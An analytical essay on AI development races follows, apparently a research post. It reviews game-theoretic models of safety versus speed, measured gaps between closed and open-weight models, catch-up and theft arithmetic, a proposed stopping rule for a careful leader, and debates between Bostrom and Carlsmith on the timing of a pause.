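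Information raises the risk because some teams learn that they would benefit from cutting corners. With private information, these are the weak teams, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. With public information, they are the teams in close races, which are more common than races between two weak teams. In the two-team example with *e* = 1, the chance that a race has a risk of 70% or more is 9% with private information and 28% with public information. Public information also makes some races very safe, because the lead is at least 1 a quarter of the time, but there are too few of these to offset the close ones.

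"Racing to the Precipice" suggests reducing enmity by building trust, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. It is more tentative about secrecy, because public information can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low, and because secrecy makes it harder for teams to reach an agreement.

### A leader that refuses to cut corners

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and let each act in its own interest, so no developer in their model is careful on principle, but the model's rules still cover that case. The figures that follow are calculated from those rules and do not appear in the paper.

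Suppose the careful developer leads by 0.3, *e* is 1, and everyone's capability is public. In equilibrium the leader's safety is 0.3 and the rival takes no precautions. The leader wins, and the risk is 70%.

If the leader instead commits publicly to full safety, it gives up a point of score, and the rival can win with any safety level below 0.7. The rival chooses a level just under 0.7, because a successful AI is worth more to it than a disaster. The risk of disaster falls to about 30%, which greatly benefits outsiders. But the leader gains nothing from its commitment, because it loses the race and, at *e* = 1, a rival's success is worth nothing to it.

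In this case, a partial commitment to safety can increase the risk. If the leader commits to a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win with safety just under 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster to about 80%. Only a commitment above 0.6 makes the outcome safer than the race. Secret restraint is worse still, because a rival that doesn't know about it stays at zero safety, wins, and is certain to cause a disaster.

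A less hostile leader might choose to let its rival win. With a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 0.5, the leader can win the race with a safety level of only 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. If it chooses full safety instead, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.9, which is worth about 0.45 to the leader. Once the lead exceeds 0.2, racing is the better choice at every level of enmity.

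All this assumes that the rival wants to be safe and will become safer when it has room to. Suppose instead that the rival's safety is stuck at 0.2, because it is careless or doesn't know how to do better. If the leader chooses full safety, the rival wins and the risk is 80%. The leader can win with any safety level below 0.5, which is its lead plus the rival's safety, so choosing a level just under 0.5 reduces the risk to just over 50%.

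At *e* = 1, the size of the lead changes the results as follows:

| Lead | Risk if both teams race | Risk if the leader is fully safe and the rival responds | Risk if the leader is fully safe and the rival stays at 0.2 | Risk if the leader just beats a rival at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 70% | 80% | 10% |

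Against a rival that responds, full safety helps most when the lead is small, because the rival needs to cut safety very little to win. When the lead is more than 0.5, the leader's safer choice is to stay in front and use the lead for precautions. Against a reckless rival, full safety makes no difference until the lead reaches 0.8, when the careful developer can be fully safe and still win.

If a capability ceiling takes the leader out of a two-team race altogether, a responsive rival has nobody left to beat, so it takes full safety precautions and the risk is zero. On these assumptions, leaving the race is better for the world than competing carefully. The result does not hold if the rival is reckless, and it weakens if a third team is close behind.

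### Races that luck can decide

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, which is implausible for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the original rules but adds luck, with a parameter *m* for the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0 the result is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the model approaches the original. A team that is 0.3 ahead on score wins 82% of the time when *m* is 5 and 95% when *m* is 10.

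Less decisive races are usually safer, because dropping a precaution hardly improves a developer's odds of winning. Luck also affects whether public information is riskier than private. In one set of results, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, it is riskier only when *m* is above about 6. The "curse" of too much information therefore seems limited to races in which a small advantage is nearly certain to win.

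Luck also reduces how much being careful lowers a developer's chance of winning. Suppose again that the rival's safety is stuck at 0.2 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If *m* is 2, a fully safe leader still wins 27% of the time, and the overall risk is about 58%. Cutting the leader's safety to 0.5 would make the scores level but raise the risk to 65%, so full safety is the better choice in a race this uncertain, even against a reckless rival.

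Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider rivals that differ in how much they mind a disaster, and they expect democracies to mind more than autocracies. A democracy racing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. A careful developer facing a riskier rival is in the same position, so part of the danger is that the rival leads it to lower its own safety standards.

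They illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The example shows that a state can take risks because it wrongly thinks it is losing. It is weak evidence for the model, because the authors chose the historical cases themselves and used only one for each of the four combinations of secrecy and gap.

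### Laggards who gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a big lead is always good for safety when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this is not always true when the race lasts several rounds. In their model, two states gradually move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely and win.

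A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and tied states may both settle for the version of the technology they understand. A laggard is dangerous when it has a fair chance of winning, but only by deploying something it doesn't yet understand. Under some conditions on the speed of progress and the risks of deployment, a race with such a laggard is more dangerous than a tie if enmity, multiplied by how well the laggard's cruder technology performs, is above a threshold. Within limits, more of either factor can make up for less of the other. Human players seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who lagged leaned more towards the unsafe option.

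A careful developer that is ahead has time for precautions, but its lead may also push the laggard to take bigger risks. The leader then has a safety reason to hurry, because finishing first prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders sometimes take more risk for this reason.

*The IAEA Solution*, a related model by Stafford and Trager, describes one way out of the race, a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the pact can hold depends on how far behind the laggard is.

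### Safety advances that get spent on speed

Inventing better safety methods and giving them away may help less than a careful developer hopes, because other developers may take more risks once each risky act is less dangerous. This is called risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts with a thought experiment in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government. Each developer can then have a safer system at the same performance, or a more powerful one at the same risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without some thought about how people deploy and govern its results.

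Stafford and colleagues quantify the effect in a race between a leader and a laggard with fairly low enmity (0.3). The outcome depends on the chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most powerful version it can build. If that chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything at first, and both use the safer version if the laggard catches up. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but both states deploy their most powerful versions if they draw level. Below 17%, they deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. Engineers who cut the risk per deployment from just over 20% to just under 17% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall.

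These are the least dangerous equilibria at each level of risk, and real states might settle on worse ones. The exact percentages also depend on the other settings. Still, the careful developer can use the model's logic to decide what to share. If its rivals are holding back because a technology frightens them, a modest improvement in safety may tempt them to use it. If they are already deploying it, as hostile rivals often do in the model, any improvement is a straightforward gain. So sharing safety methods makes most sense with the most reckless competitors, if those competitors will use them.

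Helping the careful developer directly doesn't always work either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious developer doesn't reliably make the outcome safer unless that developer differs a lot from its competitors. A developer can put the money it saves on computing into performance as well as safety.

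### When a disaster is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so a disaster is always at least as bad as losing. But they also set the loss from a disaster equal to what a team gains by winning, and a government might think that extinction is many times worse than victory is good. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using a variable, *C*, for the loss from a disaster, on a scale where a successful win is worth 1.

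In one model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has none. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability relative to one that pauses. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a halt, which makes the model more useful here than the word "pause" suggests.

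Depending on *C* and the size of the lead, both developers pause, both race, either of those outcomes is stable, or the leader pauses while the laggard races, which the authors call Subversion. For a winner-takes-all prize with little technical uncertainty, putting a lead of 0.2 into their formulas gives Subversion when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range the leader races, and above it the laggard pauses too.

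Within that range, the careful leader still wins about 62% of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe is just under 6%, compared with 15% if both race. One-sided restraint is therefore rational for the leader and useful to everyone, though it leaves some danger that a mutual pause would remove. The result is much better than in the 2013 model because safety lowers the score by only 0.15, compared with a whole point for full safety in the earlier model, and because luck gives the careful side a chance when it falls behind.

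*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a far more pessimistic conclusion. In its model the winner takes everything and both sides suffer equally from a catastrophe, so the catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when they move, and fear of it restrains neither side. The two papers differ mainly over whether a state's own caution changes the chance of disaster. If it does, a state will pause when *C* is high enough. But a state that expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway has no such reason to pause, however terrible the disaster would be.

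### Races that take time

Most of these models give each side a single decision, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) describes a repeated race in which cooperation can last if the players value the future enough, but it only sketches the proof. The sketch also relies on a theorem for games with perfect monitoring, while the inspectors in the paper miss one violation in five.

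*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further the leader goes.

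How the firms behave depends on the level of danger. Of the two kinds of equilibrium compared here, only racing is possible when the danger is low, only pacing is possible when it is high, and either can happen in between. In a pacing equilibrium, the leader may get a certain distance ahead of safety research and then stop until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower races. If the firms are level, they slow down together.

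Suppose two firms are level with safety research, and each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The firms do better by pacing together than by racing when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development. The effective hazard is the steady risk of disaster equivalent to the rising risk they would face by racing. If α − β is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster per unit of time. Faster safety research lowers the threshold. Even when the hazard is above it, the firms may not pace together, because each might still gain by breaking away.

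A firm can break away more easily if it can hide its progress. When rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that openness about capabilities usually raises the risk. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues modelled a single-shot race, in which nobody can use what they learn to reward restraint or punish a breach.

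Fudenberg and Koh's model is less useful for studying a riskier rival, because danger in the model depends only on how far the frontier has advanced, so two firms with the same capability are equally dangerous. A leader can wait for a follower that is as careful as it is, but has much less reason to wait for one that takes fewer precautions.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopted the same limit on the share of computing power they use for research, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If only one adopted the limit, the others would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be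 lost.

Most of the pressure in Gan's model comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest comes from each laboratory counting only its own share of the losses. But Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The figures are therefore conditional on that scenario and are not evidence for it.

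### Does the danger end when someone wins?

Most of these models end the race when the first AI appears and count only the winner's safety, so a careful leader can end the danger just by winning. This overstates the benefit of a careful leader, because a rival that loses may still build its own system. If either system could cause a disaster by itself, the world is safe only if both systems are safe. If the leader's system has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 20% chance, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Making the leader's system perfectly safe raises that chance only to 20%.

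Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect the outcome, but they take a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels instead of multiplying them. The race still becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

The prize for winning may also be smaller than the models assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a loser could still share in the medicines and economic growth that a rival's AI makes possible, enmity (*e*) would be lower. In the original formula, with a lead of 0.3, cutting *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's equilibrium safety to 0.6, and cutting *e* to 0.3 allows the leader to be fully safe.

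### The price of safety and beliefs about risk

The score *c* − *s* assumes that each point of protection lowers performance by one point. Nobody has measured the real rate, and it surely differs from one restriction to another. If the performance penalty for full safety is smaller than a careful developer's lead, that developer can take every precaution and still beat a rival that takes none. Reducing the penalty then helps as much as lengthening the lead. If the penalty grows as AI improves, a lead that is large enough today may not be later.

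A developer that slows down can also lose less time than one would expect. In Gan's model, a laboratory that cuts the share of its computing power going to research from 50% to 25% takes 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of computers keeps growing in the meantime.

The assumption that most helps a restrained leader is that everyone knows the risk. A responsive rival uses the room it gets to take precautions because it knows they make a disaster less likely. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary will use that room to move faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The rival stuck at 0.2 represents such people better than the responsive one does, so the careful developer's best hope against them is to stay far enough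 ahead to be safe and still finish first.

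## How long can a careful leader hold back before a riskier rival arrives?

A leader that wants to be safe and still finish first needs to know how much time its head start gives it. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two things a developer can do without anyone else's agreement. It can burn its lead, which means slowing down and using its head start to work on safety while it is still in front. Or it can drop out of the race, which means slowing down or stopping even though rivals will overtake it.

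### Burning a lead and dropping out

In an earlier essay in the series, Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or released, from its safety range, the most powerful system it could build or release safely. Development becomes dangerous when the frontier passes the range. Safety research extends the range, and restraint holds the frontier still until the range catches up. Using up a lead this way therefore helps only if the research can extend the range far enough in the months available, and if the developer can tell where the range ends.

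The main attraction of burning a lead is that one cautious company can do it alone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers it one of the less risky ways to pause. It needs no enforcement agency, and it is unlikely to become a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is strong by then, the competitor may agree to stop as well, which would extend the pause.

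A careful leader can hold back only for as long as its lead lasts. This strategy partly undermines itself when several developers adopt it, because each races to build a lead it can use up later, which shrinks the others' leads.

Dropping out has no such time limit. Carlsmith lists several reasons for it. A developer may think it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another would do so anyway. It may hope to ease the pressure on the others slightly, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It can also put more of its staff and computers into safety research and give the results away. However, the companies still in the race are as dangerous as before, unless they respond to the reduced pressure by taking more care. The developer that dropped out also falls further behind the systems that most need studying, so its research may become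 less relevant to them.

### How large are the leads?

Most public measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An open-weight model is a reasonable stand-in for the riskier rival because users can remove its safeguards.

The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required an outright higher score, the lag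 rose to six months. Epoch's earlier measurement gave an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

A leader that paused might have longer than these figures suggest. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If the followers improved at that pace, they would take about eight months to catch up with a paused leader, rather than four.

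*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has narrowed.

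The gap may have widened again since. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at attacking software.

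Other measures give somewhat different lags:

- On a test of visual reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open models about seven months behind.
- Using another general index in June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was well ahead of both.
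- *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the outside companies that host open models for private tests, because they may run them badly.

Epoch's scores also give a rough estimate of how far Chinese AI trails American AI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese model, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on this index.

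The leading American laboratories are much closer together. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February, and two weeks later OpenAI overtook it with GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 156.2 in April, about six weeks after OpenAI passed that level. Meta's Muse Spark, at 155.1, was about two months behind. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so the order of these companies is uncertain. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a small number of months.

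All of these comparisons use release dates, but laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. A company's true lead could be longer than it looks, or a rival could have an unreleased system that is just as good, so a leader would have to guess how long it can wait.

### The catch-up arithmetic

A rival with far fewer computers can still catch up, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls by a factor *f* each year, and the rival has a fraction *q* of the computing power that the leader used, the rival matches a paused leader after

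ln(1/*q*) / ln *f* years.

If a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the computing power needed to match the leader's system falls threefold each year, the rival catches up in 2.303 / 1.099 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the rival catches up in about 15 months.

Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the requirement has halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. That central estimate is close to a threefold fall each year. The interval makes a large difference to how long the leader can wait:

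| Rival's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 14 months | 8 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| One tenth | 47 months | 27 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| One hundredth | 93 months | 53 months | 33 months | 31 months |

The table assumes that the rival's computing power stays constant. If it doubles every year while the requirement falls threefold, the gap shrinks sixfold a year, and a rival that starts with a tenth of the computing power it needs catches up in 15 months instead of 25.

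Recent experience suggests that rivals may catch up even sooner. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. At a threefold rate, Moonshot should have needed more than two years to match GPT-5. Yet K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 against its 150.0, a difference well inside the margins of error. Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and open-weight developers may tune their models to public benchmarks. But the formula leaves out followers' ability to read published research and train on the leader's outputs. For a rival that can learn from the leader in these ways, 25 months looks more like an optimistic estimate of the leader's head start than a central one.

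The pace at which methods improve could also change during the pause. Carlsmith expects it to slow if the pause reduces the work on AI capabilities and the computing power available for experiments. Such a reduction is likely under a broad agreement, but much less likely when a single company stops and the rest carry on. AI systems that do AI research could instead speed up progress. If they doubled the pace, the computing power required would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the rival with a tenth of the computing power would need about 13 months. If progress ran at half speed, the same rival would need about 50 months.

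*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's view of how self-improving AI could affect the gap between laboratories. If progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress speeds up sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could get many years ahead, measured by the old pace of progress.

Suppose the rival follows the leader's path exactly a year behind. Wherever the leader stops, the rival reaches that level a year later, however steep the path is. Stopping after a period of rapid self-improvement doesn't lengthen that year, but the leader's AI can do more safety research in it. To get that advantage, the leader has to go through the rapid self-improvement first, which may be the part it most wanted to approach slowly.

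### Why theft cancels a lead

A lead in AI consists largely of information, which a rival can steal. How much of the lead disappears depends on what the rival takes.

Suppose the rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods that are a year out of date. If methods improve threefold each year, the rival is behind by a factor of 10 × 3 = 30 and needs about 37 months to catch up. If it steals the leader's methods, it is behind only by a factor of 10 and needs about 25 months. If it steals the weights, it can skip training and has the leader's finished system as soon as it can copy the file and find enough computers to run it.

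As with a published model, anyone who has the stolen weights can remove most of the leader's precautions. AISI explains that monitoring, filters and user bans depend on controlling access, and that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The leader may therefore create a riskier rival that has an equally capable system with fewer limits.

A pause also gives thieves more time to steal the model's weights. If the chance of theft is 10% a year, it is 19% over two years. Capping capabilities leaves them less to steal than building a more capable system and keeping it locked away, but it also means the leader can't study that system.

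Selling access to a model can leak its capabilities, because any customer could train their own model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Proving that a system is safe can also leak information. Carlsmith points out that a convincing case may have to reveal a developer's most sensitive methods, and if international inspectors pass those methods on, they could speed up the secret projects that the inspections were meant to prevent.

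### A stopping rule

A leader has to decide whether waiting another month is worth the danger that a riskier rival arrives first. The rule below is an original sketch, not a published result.

Suppose that whoever deploys first settles the outcome. The leader's system would cause a disaster with probability *r* if the leader deployed it today, and safety research steadily reduces *r*. A rival whose system has a higher risk, *R*, arrives at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it arrives in a short period *h* is λ*h*.

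If the leader waits for the period *h*, and *r* is falling at a rate *d* per year, its own risk drops by *dh*. But there is a chance λ*h* that the rival arrives, in which case the world faces *R* instead of *r*. That adds λ*h*(*R* − *r*) to the expected risk. Waiting therefore pays as long as

*d* > λ(*R* − *r*).

For example, let *R* be 60%, *r* be 30% and λ be 0.5, so the rival takes two years on average to arrive. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The leader should wait only while its risk is falling by more than 15 percentage points a year.

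This is a demanding standard. A leader whose risk halves every year initially cuts it at a rate of 21 percentage points a year, so it should wait. But the reductions get smaller as the gap between its risk and the rival's grows. After about three months, its risk is down to 25%, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and it should deploy. If the rival were ten years away on average (λ = 0.1), the same leader would wait about two years and bring its risk below 8%.

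The measured leads are much shorter than two years. If the leader expects its rival in six months on average, λ is 2 and its risk has to fall by 60 points a year, or 5 points a month. At four months, λ is 3 and the risk has to fall by 7.5 points a month. A risk of 30% can't fall at those rates for long, so a leader should wait only if its safety research is advancing extremely fast.

Under this rule, the safer the leader is compared with its rival, the larger *R* − *r* becomes and the stronger the leader's reason to hurry. If the two were equally safe, the right-hand side would be zero, and any progress at all would justify waiting.

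The constant rate λ is the least realistic part of the set-up. A leader certain of a six-month lead faces no danger from rivals during that time, so it should use all six months even if its research is going slowly. In practice the danger probably starts low and rises as the rival gets closer. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes the leader too impatient early on and perhaps too patient near the end. A constant rate fits theft better, because theft can happen at any time. A 10% yearly rate of theft by someone equally reckless would raise λ from 0.5 to 0.6 and the required fall from 15 points to 18.

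Like most of the race models, the rule assumes that the first deployment ends the danger. If the leader's AI cannot stop or resist the rival's, hurrying provides no protection and leaves the leader's AI less safe than it could have been.

The rule also treats *R* and λ as fixed, although a rival may slow down or take more care when it sees the leader waiting. It ignores new evidence, such as a failed safety test, that might change the leader's mind. And it relies on the leader's own estimates. If two developers each put their own risk at 30% and the other's at 60%, both would conclude that they must deploy soon, and at least one would be wrong.

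### What waiting costs the people now alive

The stopping rule covers only disasters caused by AI, but people also die of other causes while they wait for a safe AI that could help them. Bostrom's 2026 paper is about these deaths. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

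His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or if *x* is below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching. If people can instead delay while safety improves, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longer only when the risk starts very high and falls fairly slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, and achieves little if it improves very slowly. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay. A much better life after the launch shortens it, as does giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have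 less time or less to lose.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims are more limited. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and in a note on the forum version he emphasises that the best timing overall depends on other important factors. He also says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

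Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but expects it to favour a longer delay. He thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission when humanity's whole future is at risk. He also doubts that the model captures what living people want, since hardly anyone organises their life around surviving until superintelligence arrives.

Carlsmith also disputes Bostrom's death rate. Bostrom's 40 years correspond to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually, or 0.75%. The rates differ because most people are fairly young and their chance of dying rises with age. Carlsmith's 0.75% is the better estimate for a delay of a few years.

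For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks is easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. But he criticises advocates of restraint who would hold out for a formal proof of safety, or who ignore how fast the risk is falling. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI risk against background dangers in a similar way, and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity.

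Bostrom's timing models and Carlsmith's reply both assume that nobody else launches during the delay. For a leader with a close rival, the rival matters far more than the losses caused by delay. At a risk of 30%, waiting is worthwhile in Bostrom's basic timing model if the risk falls by at least about 1.7 percentage points a year. Under the stopping rule, with a rival two years away, the risk must fall by 15 points a year. A leader whose risk starts at 30% and halves every year would wait just over three years in Bostrom's model, until the risk was about 3.4%. Under the stopping rule, with the same rival, it would wait three months.

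Bostrom's paper is more useful for deciding when such a leader should use its lead. In a more detailed version of the model, safety improves fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. The best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

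If Bostrom is right about the burst of safety progress, a leader with a six-month lead should save it for the burst, because risk may fall by 5 points a month only then. A company that uses up its lead on a weaker system will have no time left when the stronger one is ready. But Bostrom assumes the burst's length and speed, so the leader can't know beforehand that it will end before the rival arrives.

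## Do rivals slow down when one developer does?

A leader that expects its rival to arrive in six months would have more time to work on safety if the rival slowed down too, and less if the rival used the pause to get ahead. The stopping rule leaves out both possibilities because it treats the rival's arrival rate as fixed. Game theory can be used to work out when a rival would gain by slowing down too. Other evidence comes from an experiment with human players and from 2026, when several AI developers publicly held back training runs or releases.

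### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players would prefer that neither raced than that both did, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. A careful developer's restraint therefore has no effect on its rival's choice in this game.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter will stay unless he expects the other to leave. Both staying and both leaving are equilibria, so the result depends on what each hunter expects of the other.

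In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other country does. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the world order that follows is somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the other.

If the other country is certain to rush, rushing as well lowers the risk of extinction and gives you a better outcome if humanity survives. If the other country holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth the added risk.

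Enmity (*e*) determines the answer. The payoffs below combine Carlsmith's percentages with the race models' scale, on which a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* and extinction is worth 0. They assume that a country rushing alone always wins, that two rushing countries are equally likely to win, and that if neither rushes, the outcome is worth the average of the two victories. This calculation is not in Carlsmith's essay.

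| What the countries do | Your payoff, *e* = 0.5 | Your payoff, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

At *e* = 0.5 this is a stag hunt, because each country does best by matching its rival. At *e* = 1 it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither rushed (0.45 each) than if both did (0.25 each). The switch comes at an enmity of about 0.89, so on these figures only very hostile rivals face a prisoner's dilemma.

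Even in a stag hunt, developers need some trust that their rivals will hold back. At *e* = 0.5, holding back is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. At *e* = 0.8, the threshold rises to 84%. Carlsmith warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling. A country that announces its opponent will obviously race gives the opponent a reason to race, while a credible sign of restraint makes cooperation more likely.

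He also describes a more hopeful case, in which holding back is the only rational choice. This can happen if a second rushed system adds to the danger. Suppose that either system alone could cause extinction and that the two fail independently. If both countries rush, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. At *e* = 0.5, rushing against a rival that rushes is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back.

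### Rivals who don't believe in the danger

Both games assume that the two sides roughly agree about the risk. Carlsmith points out that a rival who thinks the danger is unreal may rush whatever anyone else does, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. In that case the situation is neither a stag hunt, where each side holds back if the other does, nor a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

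For example, a rival with an enmity of 0.5 might believe the risk is zero. Rushing alone is then worth 1 to it, and it values both sides rushing and neither side rushing equally, at 0.75. It therefore has no reason to slow down when a careful developer does, and an agreement that neither side will rush would delay it without any benefit.

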